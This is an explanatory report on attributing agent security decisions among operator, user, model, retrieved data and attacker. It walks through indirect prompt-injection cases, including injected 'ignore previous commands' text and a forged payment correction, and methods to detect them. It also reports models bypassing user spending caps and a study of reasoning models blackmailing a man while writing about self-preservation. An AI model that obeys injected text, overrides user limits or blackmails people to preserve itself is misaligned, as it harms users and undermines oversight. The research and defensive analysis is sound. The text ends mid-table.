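# Who controls an AI agent's security-critical decisions: user, model, retrieved data and attacker

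## How an agent reaches a decision, and who supplies what

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, an email client, a bank's payment interface or a command line. A chatbot given a bad instruction may produce bad text, but the damage usually stops there unless a person or another program acts on the text. An agent's output goes straight to the tools. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes a feedback loop in which a manipulated input can change a decision, the decision can change a file or a stored memory, and the agent may later read that file or memory as a new input.

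When an agent sends money to the wrong person, it is hard to say who controlled the payment, because the model chose it based on one long text that several people wrote parts of.

### The agent loop

The context window is everything the model reads before its next step, including its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier steps and the results of its tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how this text grows. One message lists the available tools and the syntax for calling them. To call a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The program runs the tool, appends the response to the conversation and invokes the model again. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn.

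He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the same loop into symbols. At step t:

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1})

A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The context H_t consists of the user's task T_u, the agent's past actions (the A's) and its past observations (the O's), which are whatever the tools returned. π is the model, treated as a function that takes in this text and gives a probability to each possible next action, and ~ means the program draws the action A_t from those probabilities. An action may contain written reasoning and one or more tool calls. If it contains a call, the tool runs, its result O_t is added to the text, and the longer text H_{t+1} goes back into the model. Otherwise, the run ends and the agent waits for the user.

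The model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different actions on different runs. An investigator cannot tell from a single payment to the wrong account whether the model would make that payment in nine runs out of ten or one in a thousand.

In a working product, the context also contains the operator's standing instructions and the tool descriptions, which the formula omits. Here, H_t means the whole context window, including both.

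The model proposes a tool call, and separate software executes it. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the moment between the two the commitment point. It is the last chance to stop an irreversible transfer or email. An operator can install a guardrail there, which is a check that runs beside the agent and can flag or block a proposed call.

### What each party puts in

The provider is the company that trains the model. Most of its contribution lies in π and not in H_t: training settles, for instance, how likely the model is to obey an order that turns up in an email. Anthropic, in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, describes itself as the entity that trains Claude and is ultimately responsible for it. Providers can write into the text as well. OpenAI may insert system messages whose existence the developers building on its models do not know about. Published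 documents of this kind state what the provider intends, and the models can fall short of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target and concedes that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. (The text also changes: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026, while the details given here are those of the October 2025 edition.)

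The operator builds or runs the agent on top of the model. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools and decides what permissions they carry, such as whether the agent can pay a bill or only read one. It also owns the program that assembles the context window. Under the Model Spec, every message has a role that records its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets that role, not the model, and a developer can submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. So the operator decides what H_t looks like, including the role labels.

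The user supplies the request. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, points out that this may be a typed command or a standing instruction triggered by an event. Users typically do not see the operator's instructions, and they may not know which parts of a long conversation still fit in the model's context window. The user and operator can be the same person, such as a developer running her own agent.

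Part of an agent's input comes from the people who wrote the web pages, emails, documents and database entries it retrieves, most of whom don't know the user. Anthropic classes such material as "conversational inputs" and wants Claude to treat any instructions inside it as information, not as commands. OpenAI likewise gives tool output no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to it. Makers of third-party tools also supply input, since the names and descriptions of their tools usually go into the context to help the model choose among them. Google warns that a deceptive description can trick an agent into harmful actions, and *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, counts tool descriptions as an attack surface separate from tool results.

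An attacker normally has the same access as the outside authors and less than any of the other parties. In the threat model of *CounterSteer* (2026), a defence that works on the model's internal activations, the attacker controls only the content that arrives through tool results and cannot alter the system prompt, the user's message, the tool definitions or the servers. He et al. make similar assumptions and distinguish two kinds of attacker. A realistic attacker does not know the user's task and cannot watch the agent run, while an adaptive attacker knows the task and the defences and can revise the attack text based on the agent's responses. They include the adaptive attacker mainly as a stress test.

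The user, model, retrieved data and attacker play different roles in a decision, so their influence can't be divided into shares that add up to it. The user and the attacker are people with aims. Retrieved data is a channel, and the attacker usually acts only by writing into it, so counting the two separately can count one contribution twice. The model is the function that turns the assembled text into an action. It also adds text, because its earlier reasoning and tool calls stay in the context window, but it wrote those in response to text that was already there. This report's title omits the provider and the operator, who shaped the model and the text before the user typed anything.

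### Security-critical decisions

A security-critical decision is a choice of tool call or argument that can expose data, spend money, change access or alter a protected system. Many of an agent's other decisions are harmless to get wrong. For example, a clumsy search query wastes a second or two.

An agent can make a harmful decision without an attacker being involved. In Google's example, an ambiguous request leads an agent to email the wrong "Mike" and accidentally share private data.

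A tool call consists of a function and its arguments. In a payment, the function might be "send payment" and the arguments the recipient and the amount. Each part is a separate choice and can depend on a different source. Yan and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice also contains an instruction to send the money to account C. They argue that the amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. More generally, they argue that the user and the deployment must authorize the operation and its target, while outside material may support the remaining arguments. The target depends on the function. For a deletion it would be the file, and for sharing a document it would presumably be both the document and its recipient.

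Outside text can also make an action more probable without changing the agent's decision. Wu and Lim tested this in *Decision Hijacking* (2026) on Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of actions and reports a probability for each, without writing text. They rebuilt 510 attack cases from an existing benchmark and looked at the first security-critical decision after the malicious content came in. The attack text raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected that action in only 9 of the 510 cases. We can infer little from these rates about agents built on language models, which work differently. The experiment is useful because it measures the shift in probability separately from the change in choice, while a log of a single run would show only the choice.

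### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a model's input to make it depart from its intended task. In direct injection, the attacker submits the instructions himself, typically through the user input field. In indirect injection, he places them in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. That user is innocent, and her request may be harmless. Both attacks are possible because the model receives instructions and data as text in the same channel.

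Indirect prompt injection already occurs outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. He and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract sensitive information by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything. Limits that users set may also fail. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

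A prompt injection can change which function an agent calls or the arguments it passes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a banking example of each. In the first, the user asks the agent to check an incoming refund and move the same amount to a savings account, but an injected instruction to ignore previous commands makes the agent pay a bill instead. In the second, the user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The attacker inserts a false "correction" to the total, so the agent calls the right function with the right recipient but the wrong amount.

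The dinner attack is the harder of the two to defend against. He and colleagues note that restricting an agent's tools does not help when the attack uses only tools that the task needs anyway. The rule from the invoice case does not obviously help either, since it allows outside material to supply the amount, and the forged correction is outside material. *SPA* adds that an attack on an argument need not contain any instruction. If the attacker can get his own bank account into the data that the agent looks up, the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay him, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would find none.

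Injected text can also affect steps after the one at which it arrives. Once it is in the context window, the model rereads it at each later step, and if the agent saves it to long-term memory, it can reappear in an unrelated task. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a way to manage agents' memory, treats this persistence as a critical aspect of the attack.

### Alice and Mallory

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that contains most of these difficulties. A user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't include her account number, so the agent has to look it up. During the lookup, it reads a message containing a request to send the money to Mallory, security researchers' traditional name for a malicious outsider.

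By the time the model chooses the payment, its context holds text from several hands:

| Text in the context window | Who put it there |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, list of tools | The operator, partly copying from the tools' makers |
| "Transfer money to Alice" | The user |
| The call that looks up Alice's details | The model, at an earlier step |
| Alice's account number | A legitimate tool |
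| The message asking for payment to Mallory | Mallory |

The provider appears nowhere in the table, although its training determines what the model does with all five rows.

Ahad and colleagues compare three versions of a transfer. In the first, the user types Alice's account number into the request. In the second, a tool supplies the number and the agent makes the same transfer. In the third, injected text in a tool's result switches the recipient to Mallory. The transfer depends on something a tool returned in both the second and third versions, but in the second the user still chose Alice, and the tool filled in a detail the user had left open. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a study of agents that act without waiting for a request, makes the same point about outside sources in general: a web page's author may decide what the page says, but that doesn't give them the right to redefine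 the user's task.

Suppose the agent pays Mallory. "Who controlled this?" now covers at least five questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is what influenced the decision: whether the payment, or the probability of its going astray, would have been different without Mallory's message. Another is who was entitled to choose the recipient. That was the user, however strongly anyone else's text affected the decision. Ahad and colleagues insist on separating what drove the action from what the user authorized. A third question is who could steer the outcome. Mallory may have been lucky, and one success does not show that he could have chosen another sum or another victim and succeeded again. None of this settles who can fairly be blamed, because the operator may have given an agent that reads strangers' messages the power to pay without asking. Somebody must also answer to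 the user for the missing money, explain how it left the account and bear the loss, whether or not that party did anything wrong.

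## Influence: what the decision depended on

An input influenced a decision if changing that input, and leaving everything else as it was, would have changed the decision or its probability. To test whether Mallory's message influenced the payment, an investigator could restart the agent 200 times from the moment before the lookup, 100 times with the message in the tool's result and 100 times without it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 30 of the runs with the message pay Mallory and none of the others do. The message then raised the probability of the bad payment by about 0.30. In symbols, the influence is

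P(Y = 1 | do(M = present)) − P(Y = 1 | do(M = absent))

Y = 1 means the money goes to Mallory, M is his message, and do(·) means the investigator sets the value herself instead of collecting runs in which it happened to occur. Wu and Lim reported a difference of this kind, 0.043, for the model Jev.

To make the message "absent", the investigator can delete it, or replace it with either a harmless message of the same length or an ordinary note about payments. These methods may give different numbers, so she has to state which comparison she used when she makes a claim about influence.

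Even a clean comparison leaves some doubt about what caused a single payment. Suppose the agent also paid Mallory in 10 of the 100 runs without the message, perhaps because the user's address book already listed his account under Alice's name. The influence is then 0.20. If the agent reads the message and pays Mallory, these counts can't show whether it would have paid him without the message.

### The agent run as a structural causal model

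A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, which give the variable's value in terms of the things that directly affect it and some element of chance. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a value of the investigator's choosing and leaves the other equations alone. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the agent loop in this way. At each step, one equation draws the model's action from the context window and another gives the tool's result. A last one turns the finished run into a score between 0 and 1, which the investigator defines, for instance as 1 if the money reaches Mallory. Shah allows five interventions:

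| Intervention | What the investigator changes | In the payment to Mallory |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, except that the model draws one action again | Let the model choose the recipient again |
| Action | One of the agent's actions | Force a payment to Alice |
| Observation | A tool's result | Return the lookup without Mallory's message |
| Context | The history before a step | Reword the user's request |
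| Policy | The model, from one step onwards | Swap in a different model |

Because the context carries over from step to step, a change at step 2 can affect a payment at step 6, so "leaving everything else as it was" may or may not include the steps in between. Suppose that after reading Mallory's message the agent wrote itself a note giving "Alice's new account number". If the investigator deletes the message but keeps the note, the money still goes to Mallory, and the message looks harmless. To measure the message's total effect, she has to delete it, keep only the steps before it, and let the agent redo everything after it. If she keeps the note, she measures only the direct effect, which is the part of the message's influence that didn't pass through the note.

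### What a log leaves open

A log can show that Mallory's message came before the payment, but not what the agent would have done without the message, because that run never took place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a failure from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

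In ActBench, a collection of safety tests for agents, service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks counted. They were also the attack channel in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so their high share of successes doesn't show that they are more dangerous than other channels. After adjustment for the attack method and the harmful behaviour, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference. Its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so either channel could be the more dangerous one.

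Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared reading an agent's logs with re-running the agent. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact state after various steps, and re-ran the agent from each state many times to estimate V(h_t), the probability that it succeeds from step t. The loss at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t), and they call the step with the largest loss decisive. They also gave the transcripts to four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) and asked each to mark the first mistake.

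The four models marked a step as the mistake 162 times. In 107 of those cases (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the marked step. The models answered "no mistake" another 26 times, and only 7 of all 188 answers named the decisive step. Many marks were too early, and 43 came after the task was almost certainly lost. A human annotator with a software background did little better on a smaller set, where the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers checked.

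These figures need some discounting because the researchers often had only 16 continuations on each side of a marked step and could easily miss a small drop. The two GPT-6 models also agreed on nearly every run, so the four readers are closer to three independent ones. The runs also contain coding mistakes, with no attacker. Even so, in an offline estimate, restarting the agent at the point chosen using the measured values raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a model labeled lowered it slightly.

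Asking the agent why it paid Mallory doesn't settle the matter either, because the same model writes the answer with the payment already in its context. Reasons that a model writes before it acts can also have little effect on its decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines scenarios in which reasoning models can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models sometimes wrote sentences about preserving themselves, which a reader of the log would likely take for the motive. When the researchers removed such sentences and resampled what followed, the decision hardly changed. The effect was about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The study covers only one family of scenarios and four models, so it cannot tell us how often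 stated reasons have little effect, but it does show that stated reasons alone are not good evidence of influence.

### How well models name the failing step

Reading logs is slow, so researchers keep trying to use language models for it. They have usually tested the models on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, most of them by several agents working together. In each run, annotators marked the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Shah gives about 14% as the best accuracy at identifying that step. Several other papers repeat this figure, but it is now out of date.

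*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed models from 2026 on the same benchmark with plain prompts. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three others on that benchmark and its successor. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) introduced the successor in *Who&When Pro*. They built its 12,326 failed runs by replaying the opening of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept an error only if it turned success into failure. Their labels are therefore based on an intervention, rather than on a person's reading of the run as the 2025 labels were.

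| Benchmark | Models, with plain prompts | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated runs, 9 steps on average (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 43–52% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted runs, 29 steps on average (Zheng and colleagues) | The same five | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 15–38% |
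| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs (Deng and colleagues) | The same three | 64–72% |

The percentages for the hand-crafted runs appear to come from only 28 test runs, so a single run would change a score by more than three percentage points. The results for the generated runs have some outside support. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best method tested on 126 such runs identified the right step in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing.

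Deng and colleagues improved attribution by having a model first graph which later steps used which earlier information, then tracing suspicious steps through the graph. Exact-step accuracy rose to 49–53% on the old benchmark and 76–80% on the new one. The single-agent runs in the new benchmark may already be too easy. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

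High scores on Who&When Pro do not necessarily show that a method traced the cause of a failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time and so cannot compare a step with the rest of the run. It still found the injected error in 95–100% of runs from the two text systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of these systems, the written reasoning stops at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so the stopping point is enough to locate nearly every error without reading the text. Models fine-tuned on such runs scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Ordinary prompted models did not rely on this shortcut in the same way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59% on that system, and the two that were tested with the added reasoning lost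 at most 9 points.

A model with a perfect score on these benchmarks could name the step at which the agent chose to pay Mallory. An investigator would still have to find out whether the user's wording, the operator's instructions or Mallory's message led to that choice.

### Can influence be divided into shares?

Even if the message influenced the payment, it doesn't follow that the attacker had a specific share of the influence, such as 60%. Some small cases show why. Let v(S) be the probability that the agent pays Mallory when only the factors in the set S are present.

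First, suppose the payment requires four factors: the user's request for a transfer, the model's disposition to comply with instructions in tool results, the retrieval that brought the message in, and Mallory's text. Then v is 1 when all four are present and 0 when any is missing. A factor's removal effect is how much v falls when the investigator removes only that factor. Each removal effect here is 1, so they sum to 4, although there is only one payment to explain. Read as percentages, they would give each factor 100% of the influence.

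The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this double counting. Imagine adding the factors one at a time in a random order and crediting each factor with the change in v at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n factors forming the set N, the value of factor i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

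The values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between having all the factors and having none. Four factors can join in 24 orders. The payment appears only when the last factor joins, and each factor comes last in 6 of those orders, so each gets 1/4.

Removal effects can also be too small. Suppose, with the request and the model fixed for now, that the attacker has poisoned two documents, the agent reads both, and either would be enough to produce the payment. Removing one document changes nothing, because the other still produces the payment. Both removal effects are 0, and an investigator who tested the documents one at a time would clear them both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a problem for any guardrail that scores documents by deleting them one at a time. The Shapley value handles it better because it averages each document's effect over every order in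 which the documents could be added. Whichever document is added first gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2.

The Shapley shares still depend on how the investigator groups the factors. If the investigator treats Mallory's text and the retrieval that delivered it as one party, "the poisoned document", the four necessary factors become three, and each gets 1/3. The user's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3, although nothing about the payment has changed.

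An attacker could even lower his own share by planting more documents. If the decision requires both the user's request and one poisoned document, each gets 1/2. If the attacker adds a second document that could replace the first, the request gets 2/3 and each document gets 1/6. With nine such interchangeable documents, the request would get 9/10 and the documents 1/10 in total. Counting all the attacker's documents as one party brings his share back to 1/2.

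The baseline matters just as much. To work out what would have happened without the model's disposition to comply, the investigator must substitute another model. If the substitute ignores instructions in tool results, the payment disappears and the disposition counts as necessary. If the substitute follows them just as readily, the swap makes no difference, so the disposition's share falls to 0 and the other three factors get 1/3 each. Whether the user's request counts as necessary also depends on the baseline. It was necessary compared with no request at all, but it may have made no difference compared with a request to send Alice a smaller sum, since Mallory's message could have redirected that payment too.

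A percentage of control has no meaning until someone specifies which parties count and what would replace each one. Even then, the innocent user who asked for a transfer to Alice gets the same 1/4 as the attacker who tried to steal the money, because v records only whether the payment happens, not what each of them intended or had a right to decide.

### Re-running the agent to find the step

The worked cases assume that v is known. For a real agent, v has to be estimated by rerunning the agent, as Causal Agent Replay (Shah, June 2026) does. For each step k in a bad run, the method keeps the earlier actions fixed, resamples the model's action at step k, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the observed run, with confidence intervals for both the share and the difference.

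Resampling step k also resamples every later choice, so this comparison can make a harmless early step appear to have caused the outcome. Suppose an agent greets the user, chooses a payment recipient, and sends the payment. The model chooses Mallory in 30% of runs, and did so in the run under investigation. If the investigator resamples the greeting, the model also chooses the recipient again, and the share of bad outcomes falls from 1 to 0.3. Resampling the choice of recipient gives the same fall. Resampling only the sending changes nothing, because the recipient is already Mallory. The apparent effects of the three steps are therefore 0.7, 0.7 and 0, which makes the greeting look as important as the choice of recipient.

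Shah's answer is the point-of-commitment rule, which places the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which a fresh decision could still rescue the run. In the invented example, it is the choice of recipient. The rule works well when a run has one clear turning point, but it is less reliable if the model has later chances to back out. Suppose the agent would call off the payment at the sending step in 5% of re-runs. With few repetitions, that effect can't be distinguished from noise, so the rule selects the choice of recipient. Enough repetitions narrow the interval until it excludes zero, and the rule then selects the sending step even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

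Looking at one step at a time also fails when two steps cause the outcome only together. The two effects add up to about 2 if the investigator holds the other step as it was, and to about 0 if the investigator redraws it. Shah estimates Shapley values for such cases. The "factors" are now steps, and a step is "present" when it stays as it was in the bad run, while the program redraws the rest. Running every combination would take too much computation, so the program samples random orders.

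Shah checked both methods against synthetic causal models, for which the right answer was known in advance. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the point-of-commitment rule found that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a third step. Their sum was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. (The exact value falls short of 1 because redrawn steps sometimes go wrong too. It implies that each of the two does so with probability 0.3, and both together with probability 0.09.)

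This validation is synthetic, so it shows that the calculation gives the right answer when the causal structure is simple and known, but not that the method finds the true cause in an agent built on a real language model. Shah also demonstrates the method on a support agent that acted on an injected demand for a refund, where it pointed to the decision to refund rather than the call that paid the refund out. However, the tools were mock-ups, and there was no independent answer to check the result against.

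The question a test answers depends on the intervention chosen. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write up to three corrected versions of a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This is sensible for repairing agents, but in the case of the payment to Mallory it would probably always count the final payment call as responsible, because changing the recipient there fixes the outcome. On three of its four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* also used a model to predict the result of the correction instead of running it. Its "causal responsibility score" measures only whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome, so a step can score 1 even if nobody involved in it deserves blame.

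A restarted agent can also succeed by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue five times, then do the same with the agent's original action. They count only the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the change. An investigator of the payment to Mallory would need the same control. If the agent pays Alice in half the re-runs with the message still in place, a single run in which it pays Alice after the message is deleted is weak evidence that the message caused the payment to Mallory.

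### The executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want this kind of evidence to become a reporting standard. In a paper written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, they propose that researchers who claim something in an agent's history caused its action should support the claim with an executed counterfactual. The researcher freezes the run partway through, changes only the part of the history that the claim is about, and lets the same agent continue from the same state. Alternatively, she can use an estimator that needs fewer resources and has already been validated against such experiments.

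They describe four kinds of change. In Mallory's case, an investigator could repair the history by removing his message. She could keep his exact words but present them as coming from the user, which would test whether the source label matters. She could replace them with inert text of the same length. Or she could start from a clean run and insert the message. If the agent has already acted on the message, for example by saving Mallory's account in the address book, editing the history is not enough to measure the full effect. She would have to go back to before the agent saved the account.

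The proposal also requires measuring whether the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows why. They restored snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random. Five copies of each snapshot matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, so every copy was wrong in the same way. Restoring that position removed the differences. The final grade was the same throughout, and a fixed program was used in place of a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors would change a finding about a real agent.

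Existing methods don't meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp consider Causal Agent Replay the closest, but note that Shah doesn't report how often replayed actions match the originals or compare live runs with restored ones. Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that its outputs can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the way the servers batch requests affects the arithmetic. In that case, an investigator has to compare rates over many runs.

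To do this, Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and they could faithfully replay only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, using software containers built for the purpose. Testing a payment agent this way would also require a simulated bank, because repeating a real transfer hundreds of times to diagnose one failure isn't feasible.

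## How influence travels through the context window

Re-running an agent can show that Mallory's message changed a payment, but not how. Part of the explanation is that the model processes Mallory's words in the same way as the user's. The rest is that the model then rewrites those words, the agent saves them, and a later session may read them with no sign of who wrote them.

### One stream of tokens

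A language model reads its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page are all stretches of this sequence. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). At each layer it updates that vector with information from the earlier tokens, through a process called attention. In the standard design, leaving out some details, the update for token i is

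Σ over j ≤ i of a_ij v_j

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ over m ≤ i of exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Token j contributes the vector v_j, and the weight a_ij sets how much of it reaches token i. The model gets this weight by comparing two other vectors, q_i and k_j, each d numbers long. It computes all three vectors from the tokens' current vectors. The formula has no term for the author of token j, so authorship matters only if the vectors carry some trace of it. The weights are also never exactly zero, so every word of Mallory's message contributes at least slightly to what comes later.

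Applications try to show who wrote each piece of text by using role markers, which are tokens that mark the start of a system message, a user's turn or a tool result. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) object that an attacker can imitate these tokens in his own text. Exact imitation is harder now because the program inserts the markers and users cannot, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. But even a genuine marker shows only which role the application assigned to the text. The model has learned from examples how to treat the text after each marker, and no mechanism forces it to treat a tool result only as data.

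Bhattarai and Vu turn their objection into a theorem. If a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of the token stream, an attacker can write some text that the system will, with non-zero probability, treat as an instruction. They only sketch the proof. The probability could be one in a billion, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of security but doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Agents also can't ignore every outside instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that they need some third-party instructions, such as tool descriptions and add-on skills, to do their work.

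### How models infer who is speaking

Ye and colleagues tested whether models track role markers internally. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a role probe, a simple classifier that predicts the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For any new text, the probe gives a probability for each role.

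The researchers then took 200 real conversations and gave the users' messages to four open models, marked as tool output. The probe still gave the user role a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and the tool role at most 20%, so the markers did not determine the internal role. In a separate conversation about gardening, the probe gave one model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. These results suggest that wording and style affect these models' internal representation of roles much as the markers do.

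The probe also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages, framed in 212 ways, and tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a private file. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly on the probe as the user's, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of readings.

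This is a correlation, and a framing that makes a command resemble the user's might also make it more persuasive in other ways. An experiment with text that imitated a model's own reasoning gave stronger evidence. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, the probability that the text registered as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

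Role confusion can't be the whole explanation. In another test in the same paper, every model except gpt-oss-20b obeyed an ordinary command hidden in a web page at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks, which may not help against unfamiliar ones. Their probes don't test that explanation, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently.

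A model trained to respect roles can instead learn to recognize privileged instructions by the type of task. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model that did this. It did well on attack tests, but it obeyed a request to check grammar even though the request came from the user and contradicted the system's instructions. Further training, on a dataset designed to break the association between task type and privilege, raised its score on one set of attacks from 33% to 72%.

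Another approach gives data its own representation. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every data token before the first layer processes it, by splitting the vector into pairs of numbers and turning each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The same word then has different vectors in instructions and in data. An attacker cannot avoid the rotation by rewording the text, because the application decides which text is data.

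They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and measured how reliably each one followed an instruction in the instruction part of its input and ignored it in the data part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for models that had only markers and a written explanation. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation gives the model a signal that an attacker can't forge, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

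Zverev and colleagues tested single exchanges. An agent also writes its own text. When it summarizes a web page, for example, its designer has to decide whether to treat the summary as an instruction or as data.

### Explicit and implicit flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways that outside text can affect an agent's security-critical decisions. In explicit flow, part of the text appears in the arguments of a later tool call, either word for word or paraphrased. In implicit flow, the text changes what the agent does, but none of it appears in the arguments.

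If the agent copies an account number from Mallory's web page into a payment, the flow is explicit. The flow is implicit when the user types the supplier's account number and the amount, and tells the agent to pay if the supplier's page lists the order as shipped. Every argument in the payment comes from the user, but whoever wrote the page determines whether the agent pays. Searching the payment for text from the page will not reveal this influence.

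Real attacks often combine explicit and implicit flow. Cai and colleagues illustrate implicit flow with a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to an outside server instead of running code. The search result influences the choice of tool implicitly, but the server's address appears in both the result and the final call, so that part of the flow is explicit.

In an ordinary program, an investigator can find implicit flow by reading the code, because a line such as "if shipped, then pay" shows what the payment depends on. In an agent, the model makes that choice internally, and the log records only the result. Cai and colleagues' auditing tool, NeuroTaint, therefore gives a language model two versions of the history, one with the suspect text and one with a neutral replacement, and has it judge whether the agent would still have made the call. The language model only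 predicts the outcome, whereas Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for running the counterfactual. NeuroTaint also starts from calls that took place, so it has nothing to examine when a false page persuades an agent not to pay or not to send a warning.

### From a web page to a later payment

To keep track of outside text, a designer can attach a label to each piece of text and carry it along as the agent works. The standard rule, which goes back to research on secure information flow in the 1970s, is that an output takes the least trusted label among its inputs. *SPA* uses a form of it that also covers implicit flow:

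λ(output) = pc ⊔ λ(x_1) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(x_n)

λ(x_j) is the label of input j, and ⊔ combines labels by keeping the lowest level of trust (and, for secrets, the highest level of secrecy). The term pc is the label of whatever determined that the agent would reach this step. In the case of the shipped order, pc is untrusted because the page settled whether the payment went ahead, so the payment counts as untrusted even though the user typed every argument. If an agent repeats a step for each item in a list, *SPA* gives every repetition the list's label as well. A model's rewrite is an output like any other, so rewording a text can't make it more trusted.

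Suppose on Monday the user asks an agent to find out how to pay Alice's firm. The agent reads a web page that Mallory wrote, summarizes it and saves a note. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks the agent to pay Alice.

| Step | Text | Label under the rule | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent reads the page | "Alice's firm has changed banks. The new account is 4471." | Untrusted | A tool |
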